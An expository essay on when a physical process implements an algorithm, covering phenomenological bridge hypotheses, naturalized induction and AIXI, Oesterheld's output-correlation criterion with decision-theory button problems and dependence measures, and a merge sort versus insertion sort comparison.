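# When a Physical Process Runs an Algorithm: Output-Based Criteria and Sameness of Experience

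## Physical processes, algorithms and an agent's place in the world

A physical process implements an algorithm when it runs that algorithm. A laptop that calculates a tax bill implements some method of arithmetic, and so does a clerk who calculates it on paper. Philosophers of mind and computer scientists have long argued over what implementation consists in. The question also matters for describing an agent that reasons about the physical world while being part of it, because the agent has to decide which processes in its picture of the world are itself. On one view, the extent to which a process runs a program depends only on how closely its results correlate with the program's output. The standard objection is that two processes can agree in all their results and still differ in what it is like to be them, if it is like anything.

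### From a function to a machine

The greatest common divisor of two whole numbers is the largest number that divides both. For 12 and 42, it is 6. The full list of possible inputs, each paired with its output, is a function. The function doesn't specify how to compute the output from the input.

An algorithm is a step-by-step method for computing a function, and many algorithms can compute the same function. *When are two algorithms the same?* (Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich, 2008) describes two versions of Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, which reach the same answer through different steps. The first divides the larger number by the smaller, keeps the smaller number and the remainder, and repeats until the remainder is zero. From 12 and 42 it goes to 6 and 12, then stops with 6. The second subtracts the smaller number from the larger until the two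 are equal, so 12 and 42 become 12 and 30, then 12 and 18, then 12 and 6, and finally 6 and 6.

A program text is one person's way of writing down an algorithm in some language. If Ann and Bob each write a program for the subtraction version, their texts will differ in detail but use the same method. Yanofsky (2010), in *Galois Theory of Algorithms*, places algorithms between programs and functions, since many programs can implement the same algorithm and many algorithms can compute the same function.

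Everything so far has been abstract. The physical process is what happens in the laptop when Ann's program runs, or on a table when Bob takes pebbles from the larger of two heaps until the heaps match. What makes it true that the process with the pebbles runs the subtraction version rather than another algorithm or none?

The phrase "the same algorithm" has no agreed meaning even before physics comes in. Blass and colleagues think people can reasonably disagree about whether the subtraction and division versions of Euclid's method are one algorithm or two. On a Turing machine (a minimal abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape) with numbers written as tally marks, the natural way to divide is to subtract repeatedly, so the difference between the versions disappears. They conclude that no precise relation captures the intuitive notion. Yanofsky had already conceded in *Towards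 a Definition of an Algorithm* that the matter is "really a subjective decision", and his later paper studies the range of possible answers, from "every program is its own algorithm" to "any two programs for one function are the same". A 2025 paper with the same title as Blass and colleagues' work, *When are two algorithms the same?*, measures a distance between programs instead of using a yes-or-no relation.

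The other part is the link to matter, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* calls the problem of computational implementation. In the oldest answer it lists, Hilary Putnam's, someone supplies an interpretation map, a rule for which physical states count as which inputs, inner states and outputs. The system computes if its changes of state mirror the changes that the computation prescribes. Bob's map is simple. The size of the left heap is one number, the size of the right heap is the other, and every handful he removes is a subtraction. But without limits on the maps, a great many objects compute a great many things. Chalmers (1994), in *On implementing a computation*, therefore also required the causal structure of the system to mirror the formal structure of the computation, so it isn't enough that the right states happen to follow one another.

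### An agent that predicts colours

Bob can check his pebbles from outside. An agent asking which process is *itself* has no such view, and Rob Bensinger built a toy case to show what it lacks. Bensinger (2013), in *Building Phenomenological Bridges*, a post on the online forum LessWrong that grew out of notes by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, imagines an agent called Cai. Cai receives patches of cyan, magenta and yellow in groups of four:

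CYYM CYYY CYCM CYYY

Cai has to predict the next four colours. It starts by assuming that its world is a three-by-three grid of white, black or grey tiles that change by fixed local laws, and it takes itself to be the black tile in the centre. Diagonal neighbours don't affect each other in this world, so Cai can sense only the four tiles that share an edge with it. It guesses that each group of four colours describes those tiles in the order south, west, north, east.

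That still leaves Cai to work out which colour goes with which shade, and two hypotheses fit all sixteen patches.

| | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B |
|---|---|---|
| From tile to colour | Black looks cyan, white looks yellow, grey looks magenta | The same, except that a grey tile to the north looks cyan |
| Laws of the grid | Adjacent grey and white tiles trade shades, but a white tile between a white and a grey one turns black. A black tile between two white ones turns white, unless it touches a third white tile | Adjacent grey and white tiles trade shades. Nothing else changes |
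| Grid at the fourth reading | Bottom row and centre black, upper-right corner grey, the rest white | The same, but with the upper-left corner grey too |
| Next reading | CYCM | CMCM |

(The last row comes from running each set of laws forward one step, with every grey tile trading shades with all its white neighbours at once.)

The row "from tile to colour" is what Bensinger calls a phenomenological bridge hypothesis, a revisable rule that links the agent's experiences or data to physical events in its model of the world. Hypothesis A has a simpler bridge than Hypothesis B but more complex physics. In the third group, Cai sees cyan to the north. Under A, the tile there is black, but under B it is grey and Cai misperceives it. So the choice of bridge changes what Cai should think its world is made of and what it should expect to see next.

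Cai also can't solve this problem by always preferring the simpler bridge or always preferring the simpler physics. Bensinger points out that if the bridge can be arbitrarily complicated, the universe could be a single apricot, with each atom linked separately to some rich experience. A reasoner who insists on a trivially simple bridge will instead conclude that the physical world is a collection of objects shaped exactly like the reasoner's own mental states. The two kinds of complexity have to be weighed against each other, and Bensinger offers no formula for doing so.

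Suppose Cai knew the exact laws of physics and the state of every tile at every moment. This complete record would contain the tiles' shades but no colours, and nothing in it would be marked as Cai's data. Bensinger describes the gap as a type error, the programmer's term for comparing two things of different kinds. The model describes tiles (or atoms, or quantum fields), while the data arrive in the mind's own format, such as "red here, green there". An agent could examine its own transistors under a microscope and find that each one is at positive or negative voltage, but it would still have to settle whether positive voltage goes with the 1 or the 0 that it finds by introspection. That is only one bit of uncertainty, but more physics of the same sort won't remove it.

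Cai's actual position is worse, because one black tile is too simple to do Cai's reasoning. The reasoning happens either outside the grid or in some finer pattern of tiles that Cai hasn't noticed. In the second case, Cai has to work out which arrangement of tiles is running this algorithm with these colours as its input, so a bridge hypothesis that covers the agent's own hardware is a claim about implementation.

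Bensinger thinks the designers couldn't just fix the bridge in advance and forbid any doubt about it. They aren't certain how the agent's perceptions arise from its physics, and an agent whose hardware later changed would be stuck with a rule about its old hardware.

### Reasoners who stand outside the world

In a 2014 wiki entry for LessWrong, Bensinger gave the name "naturalized induction" to the general task of building an algorithm that learns and predicts from data while treating itself, its data and its hypotheses as reducible to the physical things it posits.

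Solomonoff induction, the leading formal model of learning, is an idealized method that no real computer could carry out in full. It considers every computer program that might have produced the data so far and gives each a weight that halves with every extra bit of length, so a program ten bits longer than another starts with about a thousandth of the other's weight. AIXI, devised by Marcus Hutter, uses this kind of prediction to choose actions. *Bridge Collapse* (Bensinger, 2014) describes the arrangement as two machines, Alice (the agent) and Everett (everything else). Each bit that one machine prints appears on the other's input tape.

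Suppose Alice considers four hypotheses about Everett, each with a probability of 25 per cent: he always prints 0, he always prints 1, he repeats her last bit, or he prints its opposite. She prints 1 and gets 1 back. This rules out "always 0" and "opposite", and the remaining two rise to 50 per cent each. Her reasoning is good, and she never had to ask where her data were, because whoever drew the diagram had put them on the input tape. Her bridge rule, that a 0 from Everett is a 0 perceived and a 1 is a 1 perceived, is an axiom, and she considers no alternatives to it.

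A program on Solomonoff's list could still contain a bridge, if it simulates an entire physical world and then reads off the bits at a particular spot. But the method scores the program only by the bits it outputs. Nothing requires the method to treat that spot as the place where its own computation runs, or to account for what would follow if something happened there.

Bensinger calls such reasoners Cartesian, after Descartes's separation of mind and body. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, accept the label for AIXI and compare it to a person playing a video game, who sees a screen and presses buttons but never supposes that the game is running him. A Cartesian Cai can't consider that a pill might rewrite its memory, because in its hypotheses the world can affect it only by sending colours. It also has no hypothesis in which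 an anvil lands on its tile and the colours stop.

V_V, a commenter on *Bridge Collapse*, doubted that the distinction is fundamental. V_V argued that an intelligent agent will learn a model of itself if its observations require one, and that humans start out as intuitive dualists and then revise their view. That seems right about humans, who can imagine the memory pill without any training. The argument applies less well to an agent whose hypotheses include no model of itself, because evidence can only shift weight among the hypotheses an agent already has.

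AIXI's hypotheses also exclude any world with a second AIXI in it, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out, because AIXI is uncomputable and the environments it considers are all simpler than it is in the relevant sense. Reflective AIXI widens the range of hypotheses to include agents of its own kind. Wyeth and Hutter study "joint AIXI", which predicts its own actions and its percepts by the same rules. They prove that it can fail to learn even a world that simply echoes its last action, if an adversary picks the actions, and that a rescaled version learns every deterministic environment in their class. Both designs make progress on whether an agent can think about things as complex as itself. But in both, the agent still receives its history as a ready-made string of actions and percepts, and never has to find that string among the particles of a physical world.

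### Three ways to be the same

An agent that does have to locate itself in the world needs a standard for when a process it finds is close enough to count as itself. There are three candidate standards, and much of the confusion in this area comes from switching between them.

Two processes are output-equivalent when they give the same output for every input or, if they take no input, the same single output. The two versions of Euclid's method are output-equivalent.

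Step equivalence also requires inner states and transitions to match. It implies output equivalence if the match covers inputs and outputs. How strict it is depends on what counts as a state. Blass and colleagues describe a program that walks down a tree of yes-or-no questions, looking up seven values on the way, and a second program that looks up all 63 answers every time. If each does its work in a single step, the two have the same states and transitions, and Blass and colleagues call them "behaviorally equivalent". The term can mislead because it sounds like a claim about outputs. To distinguish the programs by their lookups, one has to describe them in enough detail to include the lookups.

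Two processes are subjectively equivalent when they have the same experience, if they have any. No one can determine this by reading a program's text. Whether it follows from output equivalence, step equivalence, or neither is open to debate.

The word "functional" makes the argument harder to follow because it has two meanings. Caspar Oesterheld, a researcher in decision theory, wrote in 2017 of matching processes to algorithms on a functional basis, by which he meant a test of results. This is close to the mathematical sense of "function", a pairing of inputs with outputs. Functionalism in the philosophy of mind also takes inner states into account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines it as the view that what makes a state a pain or a desire is its causal relations to sensory stimulation, to behaviour *and to other mental states*. Ned Block argues in *Troubles with Functionalism*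 that, on this view, a system could have all the right inputs and outputs and still lack the desire in question, because it lacks inner states related in the right way. A behaviourist, who looks only at inputs and outputs, would have to say that the system has the desire. So a functionalist has no reason to accept a "functional" test in Oesterheld's sense, and good reason to object to it.

### What depends on the answer

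Suppose an agent considers four possible worlds equally likely and then sees a green flash. Two of the worlds contain exactly one process that runs the agent's algorithm and receives a green flash. The third contains no such process. The fourth contains a machine that receives the flash and gives every answer the agent would give, but by quite different steps. If the machine counts as an instance of the agent, three worlds remain possible, each with probability one third; otherwise only the first two remain, each with probability one half.

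Two agents who saw the same flash and want the same things can choose differently if one uses the strict count and the other the generous count. Suppose an act is worth 1 in each of the two uncontested worlds and −5 in the world with the machine. On the strict count, its expected value is 1, so the agent should go ahead. On the generous count, its expected value is (1 + 1 − 5)/3, or −1, so the agent should refrain.

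The choice of criterion also matters morally. Anyone who wants to reduce suffering has to know where it occurs, and if having an experience comes down to running the right algorithm, then a criterion for implementing an algorithm is also a criterion for identifying who suffers. If a machine produced all of a person's cries and pleas through steps unlike anything in that person's head, a criterion based only on outputs would count it as another person in pain, while one based on the steps might not.

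## The proposal that matching outputs make an implementation

In a September 2017 post on naturalized induction, Caspar Oesterheld considered a generous "functional" test for counting instances of a program, but largely rejected it in the same paragraph. Under this test, a physical process A implements a program p to the extent that A's results correlate with p's output. If Bob's heaps of pebbles end at the number that Ann's program prints for many pairs of starting numbers, then Bob's table implements Ann's program to a high degree, whatever Bob does with the pebbles in between.

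Oesterheld thought this went in the right direction, but it felt inappropriate to him as a phenomenological bridge. His main reason was the standard objection about experience, which he illustrated with two sorting methods. He added in brackets a technical worry that the dependence between two random variables isn't a single number, so it is unclear how to turn their joint distribution into a single probability that the process implements the program. He nevertheless defended the idea that October in *A behaviorist approach to building phenomenological bridges*, which Johannes Treutlein shared a month later on the Alignment Forum, an online venue for AI safety research.

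### Two problems with buttons

Oesterheld built two small problems in which much depends on who counts as an instance of an algorithm. In One Button Per Agent, two similar agents who want the same things each sit in a room with a button. Pressing agent 1's button creates 1 unit of value, and pressing agent 2's creates −50. Dee, the agent who must decide whether to press, knows that agent 1 is an instance of her algorithm.

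That depends on whether agent 2 is an instance too, and on how Dee chooses. A causal agent picks the act with the best effects, while an evidential agent picks the act she would be happiest to learn she had chosen. The evidential agent therefore treats her own choice as evidence even about things she can't affect.

Suppose first that agent 2 doesn't count. Then Dee is agent 1, and her button does nothing to the other room. A causal Dee gains 1 by pressing, so she presses. An evidential Dee also has to consider what her choice indicates about agent 2. Let *a* be the probability that agent 2 presses if Dee presses, and *b* the probability that agent 2 presses if Dee doesn't. Her expected values are:

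- if she presses: 1 − 50*a*
- if she refrains: −50*b*

Pressing is better only if 1 − 50*a* is greater than −50*b*, which means *a* − *b* must be less than 0.02, so very little correlation is enough to stop her from pressing. If the agents are so alike that *a* is 0.95 and *b* is 0.05, the expected value is −46.5 for pressing and −2.5 for refraining.

If agent 2 does count, Dee can no longer tell which room she is in. If she gives each room a probability of one half, a causal Dee expects ½ × 1 + ½ × (−50) = −24.5 from pressing, and refrains. An evidential Dee also considers the other agent's likely response. If *d* = *a* − *b* is the same in both directions, pressing changes her expectation by 1 − 50*d* if she is agent 1 and by −50 + *d* if she is agent 2. The average is −24.5 × (1 + *d*), which is −24.5 when the two choices are unrelated (*d* = 0) and −49 when the agents always do the same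 (*d* = 1).

(The even split between rooms is an assumption. How to divide one's probability among several instances of oneself is a dispute of its own, and Oesterheld set it aside. A causal Dee would press if she were more than 50/51 sure, about 98 per cent, of being in room 1.)

In One Button Per World, there is only one agent with a button. Either world 1 is actual and its button creates 1, or world 2 is actual and its button creates −50. Dee knows that the agent in world 1 is an instance of her. If the agent in world 2 isn't, Dee's existence rules out world 2, and pressing is safe. A reader of the post asked whether Oesterheld meant only that Dee isn't *in* world 2. He replied that he meant the stronger claim that the two worlds exclude each other, so if she is in world 1, there is no world 2. If the agent in world 2 is also an instance of her, and the two worlds started out equally likely,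 pressing again has an expected value of −24.5.

| Gain from pressing | Other agent isn't an instance | Other agent is an instance |
|---|---|---|
| One Button Per Agent, causal Dee | +1 | −24.5 |
| One Button Per Agent, evidential Dee | 1 − 50*d* | −24.5 × (1 + *d*) |
| One Button Per World, either Dee | +1 | −24.5 |

In both problems, a causal agent's choice reverses when the count changes. As Oesterheld notes, she has no control through correlation, so she takes another agent's button into account only if she thinks she might *be* that agent. In One Button Per Agent, an evidential agent who wrongly leaves agent 2 out of the count often still refrains from pressing, because her choice is correlated with agent 2's. In One Button Per World, correlation doesn't correct the mistake, because once she has excluded world 2, she thinks there is nobody there for her choice to be evidence about.

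Some philosophers would not call this refusal protection, because pressing in room 1 has no effect on room 2. David Lewis complained in 1981 that evidential decision theory recommends an irrational policy of managing the news. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree with Lewis's verdict but reject his evidence for it, Newcomb's problem, because several rival theories give the same answer there as the evidential one. Oesterheld regards One Button Per Agent as essentially Newcomb's problem, with possible added doubt about which agent one is. So the evidential refusal isn't an obvious mistake, but it can't serve as neutral proof that correlation is what matters. One Button Per World is the cleaner case here, because both theories agree on it and only the count of instances is in dispute.

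### Agreement and information

Applying the output-correlation criterion requires a measure of correlation, usually Pearson's coefficient. This is the covariance of the two variables (the average product of their deviations from their means) divided by the product of their standard deviations (Tjøstheim, Otneim and Støve, 2018, *Statistical dependence*). It ranges from −1 to +1.

Suppose Ann writes a program that prints "yes" (1) for even numbers and "no" (0) for odd ones, and runs it on every number from 1 to 1,000. A noisy device given the same numbers gets 450 of the 500 even numbers and 450 of the 500 odd ones right, so it matches the program 90 per cent of the time. Both print "yes" in 45 per cent of cases. If their outputs were unrelated, that would happen in 25 per cent of cases, so the covariance is 0.45 − 0.25, or 0.20. Each output has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the correlation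 is 0.20/(0.5 × 0.5), or 0.8.

Now suppose Ann's program prints "yes" only for multiples of ten. A painted sign reading "no" will also match this program 90 per cent of the time. But the sign would read "no" whatever the program printed, so looking at it tells you nothing about the program's output. Because the sign's output never varies, its standard deviation is zero, and Pearson's formula divides zero by zero and gives no value. *Notes on the interpretation of dependence measures* (2020) recommends removing constant variables before any analysis because they are independent of everything. The criterion gives the right result here, provided that "correlate" means more than "agree". If the rate of agreement were the degree of implementation, the sign would count as a 90 per cent implementation of the program.

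A device that always gives the opposite answer is harder to classify. It prints "no" for every even number and "yes" for every odd one, so it never agrees with the parity program, and its correlation with it is −1. Yet anyone who sees its answer knows the program's answer for certain, so an evidential agent should care about it a great deal. If agent 2 always does the opposite of what Dee does, *a* is 0 and *b* is 1. If Dee also knows that she is in room 1, she gains 51 by pressing: 1 from her own button and 50 because agent 2 then doesn't press hers.

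Read literally, Oesterheld's wording implies that the contrary device implements Ann's program to the extent of minus one, which has no clear meaning. Ignoring the minus sign would make the device a perfect implementation, on a par with a faithful copy. That reading has some merit, because swapping the labels on the device's two lights would make it a faithful copy, and physics doesn't fix which light means "yes". Bensinger's agent with the microscope had the same trouble deciding whether positive voltage was a 1 or a 0. But the sign of the correlation depends on the interpretation map, and the criterion doesn't include a rule for choosing one.

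### From a joint distribution to one number

Oesterheld's technical worry is partly right. *Towards a universal representation of statistical dependence* (Geenens, 2023) proposes an exact definition of what has to be captured. It defines the dependence between variables as exactly the information needed, in addition to each variable's own distribution, to recover their joint distribution.

With two yes-or-no variables, this further information is a single number. The probabilities of the four possible combinations sum to 1, which leaves three free numbers, and how often each variable is "yes" accounts for two of them. Geenens relies on earlier results to show that the remaining number has to be the odds ratio or something equivalent to it. The odds ratio is the product of the probabilities of the two ways to agree, divided by the product of the probabilities of the two ways to disagree. Pearson's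 correlation doesn't qualify because the values it can take depend on how often each variable is "yes".

A cautious device, which prints "yes" for 100 of the 500 even numbers and one odd number, illustrates the difference. The table below compares the devices with the parity program. Its last column gives the mutual information between each device's output and the program's, which measures how many bits one learns about one output from the other.

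| Process | Agreement | Correlation | Odds ratio | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy device | 90% | 0.8 | 81 | 0.53 bits |
| Cautious device | 59.9% | 0.33 | about 125 | 0.10 bits |
| Contrary device | 0% | −1 | 0 | 1 bit |
| Sign that reads "no" | 50% | none | none | 0 bits |

The noisy device implements the program better than the cautious one by correlation but worse by odds ratio. The cautious device's correlation with the parity program is 0.33, close to the maximum of about 0.34 for any process that prints "yes" as rarely. The contrary device ranks first by mutual information. *From Dependence to Causation* (2016) notes that two variables are independent if their mutual information is zero, while correlation measures only how close their relation is to a straight line. Mutual information is therefore the safer test for whether any link exists, but it does not distinguish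 a copy from an opposite.

With more than two possible outputs, Oesterheld's claim holds in full. If the program and the process can each print any of ten digits, fixing the frequencies of the digits for both still leaves 81 free numbers in their joint distribution. Pearson's correlation can be zero even when the outputs are linked. Tjøstheim and colleagues use the textbook example in which one variable is the square of the other. Suppose that a program prints −1, 0 or 1 equally often and a process prints the square of the program's output. The program's output determines the process's, and the two agree in two cases out of three, but their correlation is zero. If the outputs are words, someone has to code them as numbers before computing a correlation, and the result can depend on the code chosen.

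A single measure is still possible, and it can be useful even though it leaves things out. *A geometric view on Pearson's correlation coefficient and a generalization of it* (2018) repeats an earlier warning that one number can never fully reveal the nature of a dependence, then develops one number for its strength. Geenens also ends with a single measure. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), agents play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The agents observe just one number for how similar they are. The paper proves that this allows the same cooperative outcomes as letting them read each other's source code.

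What such a result can't supply is a reason to pick one summary as *the* degree of implementation. The button problems don't supply one either. The quantity on which an evidential Dee's choice turned was *a* − *b*. In statistical terms this is a slope, and by a formula that Tjøstheim and colleagues give, the slope equals the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two standard deviations. Two cases can therefore have the same correlation and call for different choices. Let Dee be agent 1, and equally likely to press or not:

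- Agent 2 presses with probability 0.525 if Dee presses and 0.475 if she doesn't. The correlation is 0.05. Pressing changes Dee's expectation by 1 − 50 × 0.05 = −1.5, so she should refrain.
- Agent 2 presses with probability 0.005 if Dee presses and never otherwise. The correlation is again about 0.05. Pressing changes her expectation by 1 − 50 × 0.005 = 0.75, so she should press.

Oesterheld's paragraph also moves from an *extent* to a *likelihood*, which are different things. Suppose agent 2 scores 0.03 on some chosen measure. This could mean that agent 2 is 3 per cent of an instance, and that Dee should give room 2 a weight of 0.03 for every 1 she gives room 1. Or it could mean that there is a 3 per cent chance that agent 2 is a full instance, in which case Dee would be equally likely to be in either room. On the first reading, a causal Dee expects about −0.49 from pressing, so she refrains;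 on the second, she expects about +0.24, so she presses.

### Requiring a perfect match

Oesterheld had a remedy available. If a process either implements a program or doesn't, one could require perfect correlation. There would then be no degrees of implementation to weigh.

The strict rule also excludes nearly every real machine. If a laptop runs Ann's program a billion times and makes one error because a stray particle flipped a bit, it no longer correlates perfectly with the program, so the rule implies that it doesn't run the program. In One Button Per Agent, if agent 2 does what a causal Dee does 999 times in 1,000, the strict rule still excludes agent 2. Dee is therefore sure that she is agent 1 and presses for her gain of 1. Agent 2 almost certainly presses as well, and the two of them end up with about −49. One could lower the threshold to 99 per cent, but then one would again have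 to choose a measure, and also explain why the threshold is 99 and not 98.

The rule is also too lax, because Pearson's coefficient reaches +1 whenever one variable is an increasing linear function of the other. A process that prints temperatures in Fahrenheit correlates perfectly with a program that prints the same temperatures in Celsius, though the two outputs agree only at −40 degrees. The rule would have to require output equivalence under a chosen interpretation map to guarantee the same output. This remedy does not answer Oesterheld's main objection, because his two sorting methods already produce identical outputs.

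### What the probabilities range over

Two outputs can be correlated only if both vary. Ann's program for the greatest common divisor prints 6 every time it runs on 12 and 42. Because the program is deterministic and its input is fixed, its output has a standard deviation of zero, like the painted sign's, so nothing correlates with it, not even the output of a second laptop running the same program. Oesterheld's post refers to two random variables but doesn't specify where the randomness comes from. It allows two answers, which have quite different consequences.

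The sorting example suggests that the variation comes from the inputs. One gives the program and the process many lists, or many pairs of numbers, and compares the results. Someone then has to decide how often each input comes up. A parity device that works perfectly up to 900 and prints "no" for every number above it matches Ann's program on 95 per cent of the numbers from 1 to 1,000. It is always right for a user who never goes above 900 and always wrong for one who tries only even numbers above 900. The device's physics is the same in all three cases. Most processes in the world also receive only one input, once. Saying how such a process correlates with a program over a thousand inputs requires saying what it *would have done* with the other 999, which no record of its actual results contains.

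The button problems suggest that the variation lies in a reasoner's uncertainty. Someone who doesn't know whether the thousandth decimal digit of pi is even might give "even" a probability of one half, though the digit isn't random. If two calculators are about to work it out, she should be unsure what either will display but nearly certain that they will display the same digit. So for her, the two results correlate almost perfectly. Dee is in the same position with her own algorithm. She can't know its output before she has decided, and the probabilities *a* and *b* make sense only because she doesn't know it.

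Uncertainty about the result therefore seems the natural source of variation for making a choice, but it has an odd consequence as an account of implementation. Once the person has looked up the digit, she is no longer uncertain about either display, and the correlation vanishes even though the calculators haven't changed. If the degree of implementation were this kind of correlation, a machine would stop running a program because someone looked up the result. The criterion also becomes very permissive, because a slip of paper on which a friend has copied the digit correlates with the program as well as a calculator does.

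Varying the inputs avoids this dependence on what a person happens to know, but it makes the criterion depend on which inputs a person chooses to consider.

### Whether there is a fact to find

Oesterheld suspected a more fundamental problem than the choice of a measure. He doubted that claims about whether a particular physical process implements a particular algorithm can be objectively true or false, because there seemed to be no way to test them. He thought the philosophical literature was worth checking before giving up on bridges, but he was sceptical enough to spend the rest of the post on a decision theory that doesn't need them.

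A reader argued that if it isn't an objective matter whether an algorithm exists in the world, then neither is whether an agent exists, so there can be no objectively correct theory of how agents should decide. Oesterheld largely accepted this. He suggested that decision theories may be like axioms, goals or prior probabilities (the ones a reasoner starts with before any evidence), which people can use to justify other things but can't justify from nothing. The reader replied that a starting point can still be true or false, through its relation to reality, even if nobody can prove it.

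The reader's answer exposes a weak step in the argument about testing. The fact that nobody can test a statement doesn't show that it has no truth value, unless we assume that only testable statements have one. The argument should also specify what can't be tested. Once people agree on an interpretation map, a range of inputs and a measure, they can test whether Bob's table meets the output-correlation criterion by setting out pebbles and counting them, but this can't settle whether a table that meets the criterion thereby runs Ann's program or merely ends up with the same numbers.

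## Merge sort and insertion sort: the same output by different steps

Oesterheld illustrated his objection about experience with two sorting methods that are simple enough to work through by hand. Suppose Ann and Bob each have four cards that read 4, 3, 2, 1 from left to right and want to put them in ascending order.

Ann uses insertion sort. She goes through the cards from left to right and moves each one left past every larger card. The 3 goes past the 4, which takes one comparison. The 2 goes past the 4 and the 3, which takes two, and the 1 goes past the other three cards, which takes three. That makes 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 comparisons.

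Bob uses merge sort. He splits the row into two halves, sorts each half by the same method, and then merges them by repeatedly comparing the front cards of the two halves and taking the smaller. He compares 4 with 3 and 2 with 1, which gives him the sorted halves 3, 4 and 1, 2. To merge them, he compares 3 with 1 and takes the 1, then compares 3 with 2 and takes the 2. His right half is now empty, so he adds the 3 and the 4 without comparing them again, and he has made four comparisons in total.

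| | Ann (insertion sort) | Bob (merge sort) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 3 2 1 | 4 3 2 1 |
| Next | 3 4 2 1 | 3 4 2 1 |
| Next | 2 3 4 1 | 3 4 1 2 |
| End | 1 2 3 4 | 1 2 3 4 |

If the cards start out as 1, 2, 3, 4, Ann compares each card after the first only with its left neighbour, so she makes three comparisons. Bob makes four again: 1 with 2, 3 with 4, 1 with 3, and 2 with 3. So Ann makes fewer comparisons than Bob on this row, but more on the other.

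The gap can become very large with more cards. For *n* cards, Ann makes between *n* − 1 and *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons, and her average over shuffled rows grows with the square of *n*. Bob's count grows roughly as *n* times log₂ *n*, where log₂ *n* is the number of times *n* must be halved to reach one. Doubling the length of a long shuffled row multiplies Ann's comparisons by about four and Bob's by a little more than two.

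| Comparisons for 1,000 cards | Insertion sort | Merge sort |
|---|---|---|
| Already in order | 999 | 4,932 |
| Shuffled, on average | about 250,700 | about 8,700 |
| In reverse order | 499,500 | 5,044 |
| Worst case | 499,500 | 8,977 |

(The figures for merge sort assume that when Bob halves an odd number of cards, the spare one goes to the right.)

### Why the outputs agree

Ann and Bob only move cards around, so each ends with the cards they started with. Both also end with a row in ascending order. The cards Ann has already placed are always in order, because each new card stops with only larger cards to its right and no larger card to its left. When Bob merges two sorted halves, he always takes the smallest card that remains, because the smallest card in each half is at its front. There is only one way to write a given collection of numbers in ascending order, so the two final rows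 are the same, regardless of the number of cards or their starting order.

Two correct sorting methods can give different outputs when records have equal keys. Suppose each card carries a name and a mark, and Ann and Bob sort by mark. "Cy 3, Di 3" and "Di 3, Cy 3" are both in ascending order, so either is correct. A sorting method is called stable if it keeps records with equal keys in their original order. Ann's method is stable if she moves a card only past cards with strictly higher marks, and Bob's is stable if he takes from the left half whenever the front cards tie. If both methods are stable, only one final row is possible, so the outputs match. But if Bob takes from the right half on ties, he turns "Cy 3, Di 3" into "Di 3, Cy 3", while Ann's stable method keeps the original order.

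Bob makes the same moves under either tie-breaking rule when the cards have no ties. If some cards tie, his stable version always gives the same output as Ann's insertion sort but sometimes a different output from his unstable version. By the output criterion, Bob's stable merge sort is therefore closer to insertion sort than to his unstable merge sort, which is odd because the two merge sorts differ only in how they break ties.

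### The missing premise

Oesterheld wrote that the two methods give the same output for any input even though they have very different "subjective experiences", and he left it there. Written out in full, the argument goes something like this:

1. Merge sort and insertion sort give the same output for every input.
2. So, under the output-correlation criterion, a process that runs one of them also implements the other.
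3. The two methods go through different inner steps.
4. A difference in inner steps makes, or could make, a difference in experience.
5. A phenomenological bridge shouldn't match a process to an algorithm if the process lacks the experience that goes with running that algorithm.
6. So the criterion is no good as a phenomenological bridge.

The proof above supports the claim about outputs, and the card rows show that the steps differ. Oesterheld didn't state the link between steps and experience, but the argument depends on it.

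The link is implausibly strong if it uses the word "makes". Ann can move the 2 to the front by swapping it with the 4 and then with the 3, or she can lift it out, slide the other two along, and drop it into the gap. If every such difference changed the experience, hardly any two machines would have the same experience, and a bridge that required the same experience would match an agent to almost nothing except itself.

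The link is weaker with "could make", but a single possible exception is still enough to refute the criterion if it is supposed to guarantee that processes with matching outputs share an experience. If it is only supposed to be a useful rule of thumb, we would also need to know how common the exceptions are. Functionalists have a reason to accept the weaker link for minds, because they take inner states into account. Someone who thinks experience depends only on outward behaviour will deny that there could be an exception, and two sorting routines give that person no reason to reconsider. Whether any evidence could reveal a difference in experience is a further problem.

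### What a sorting routine could experience

Oesterheld put "subjective experiences" in quotation marks, presumably because it is strange to ask what it is like to be a sorting routine. If neither routine has experiences, the two don't differ in experience, and the example, taken literally, isn't a counterexample.

We could instead take "experience" to mean the data that a routine receives as it runs. On the input 4, 3, 2, 1, insertion sort receives the results of six comparisons and merge sort receives the results of four, so in this sense their experiences clearly differ. But receiving data is one of a routine's steps, so steps and experience are now linked more or less by definition, and the argument shows only that a test of outputs ignores steps.

 

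This looser reading still matters for a phenomenological bridge, because an agent has data while it is working, not just when it finishes. Suppose an agent notices halfway through a sort that it is holding the row 2, 3, 4, 1. That row appears at one moment on Ann's table but never on Bob's. If the agent matches itself to Bob's table because the final rows agree, no event on that table corresponds to this piece of data. This problem arises whether or not anyone feels anything. A defender of the criterion could avoid it by counting only inputs and final answers as data, but that would exclude much of what an agent finds when it introspects.

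On the most charitable reading, the sorting routines stand in for two larger programs that both give all of a person's replies, one by that person's own steps and the other by different steps. The claim about experience is no longer strange when applied to those programs. But the sorting example then shows only that such a pair is possible in principle. It doesn't support the claim that the two programs would differ in experience.

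### Counting the steps as outputs

A defender of the criterion can also reply that the outputs differed. Bob finishes sorting 4, 3, 2, 1 after fewer comparisons than Ann, and a camera above the tables would record different intermediate rows. If timing or intermediate rows count as output, the criterion distinguishes the two methods.

Timing does separate them, at least on average. Across the 24 possible starting orders of four different cards, Ann makes three to six comparisons and Bob makes four or five. Their counts are equal for ten of these orders, and the correlation between the counts is only about 0.12. If the cards are drawn from a larger deck, the final row varies from draw to draw, but Ann's and Bob's rows still match every time. How closely the two processes match therefore depends on whether "result" means the final row or the number of comparisons.

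But timing is a poor guide to the steps. On 1, 2, 4, 3, both methods take four comparisons, though not the same four. If Ann and Bob agree to wait a full minute before showing their cards, the difference in timing disappears, but each still makes the same comparisons as before.

Recording the intermediate rows works better on 4, 3, 2, 1, where the two methods differ in one row. It doesn't work on 1, 2, 3, 4, because neither Ann nor Bob moves a card, so the camera records the same row throughout. To tell the methods apart there, one would have to record which cards Ann and Bob compare.

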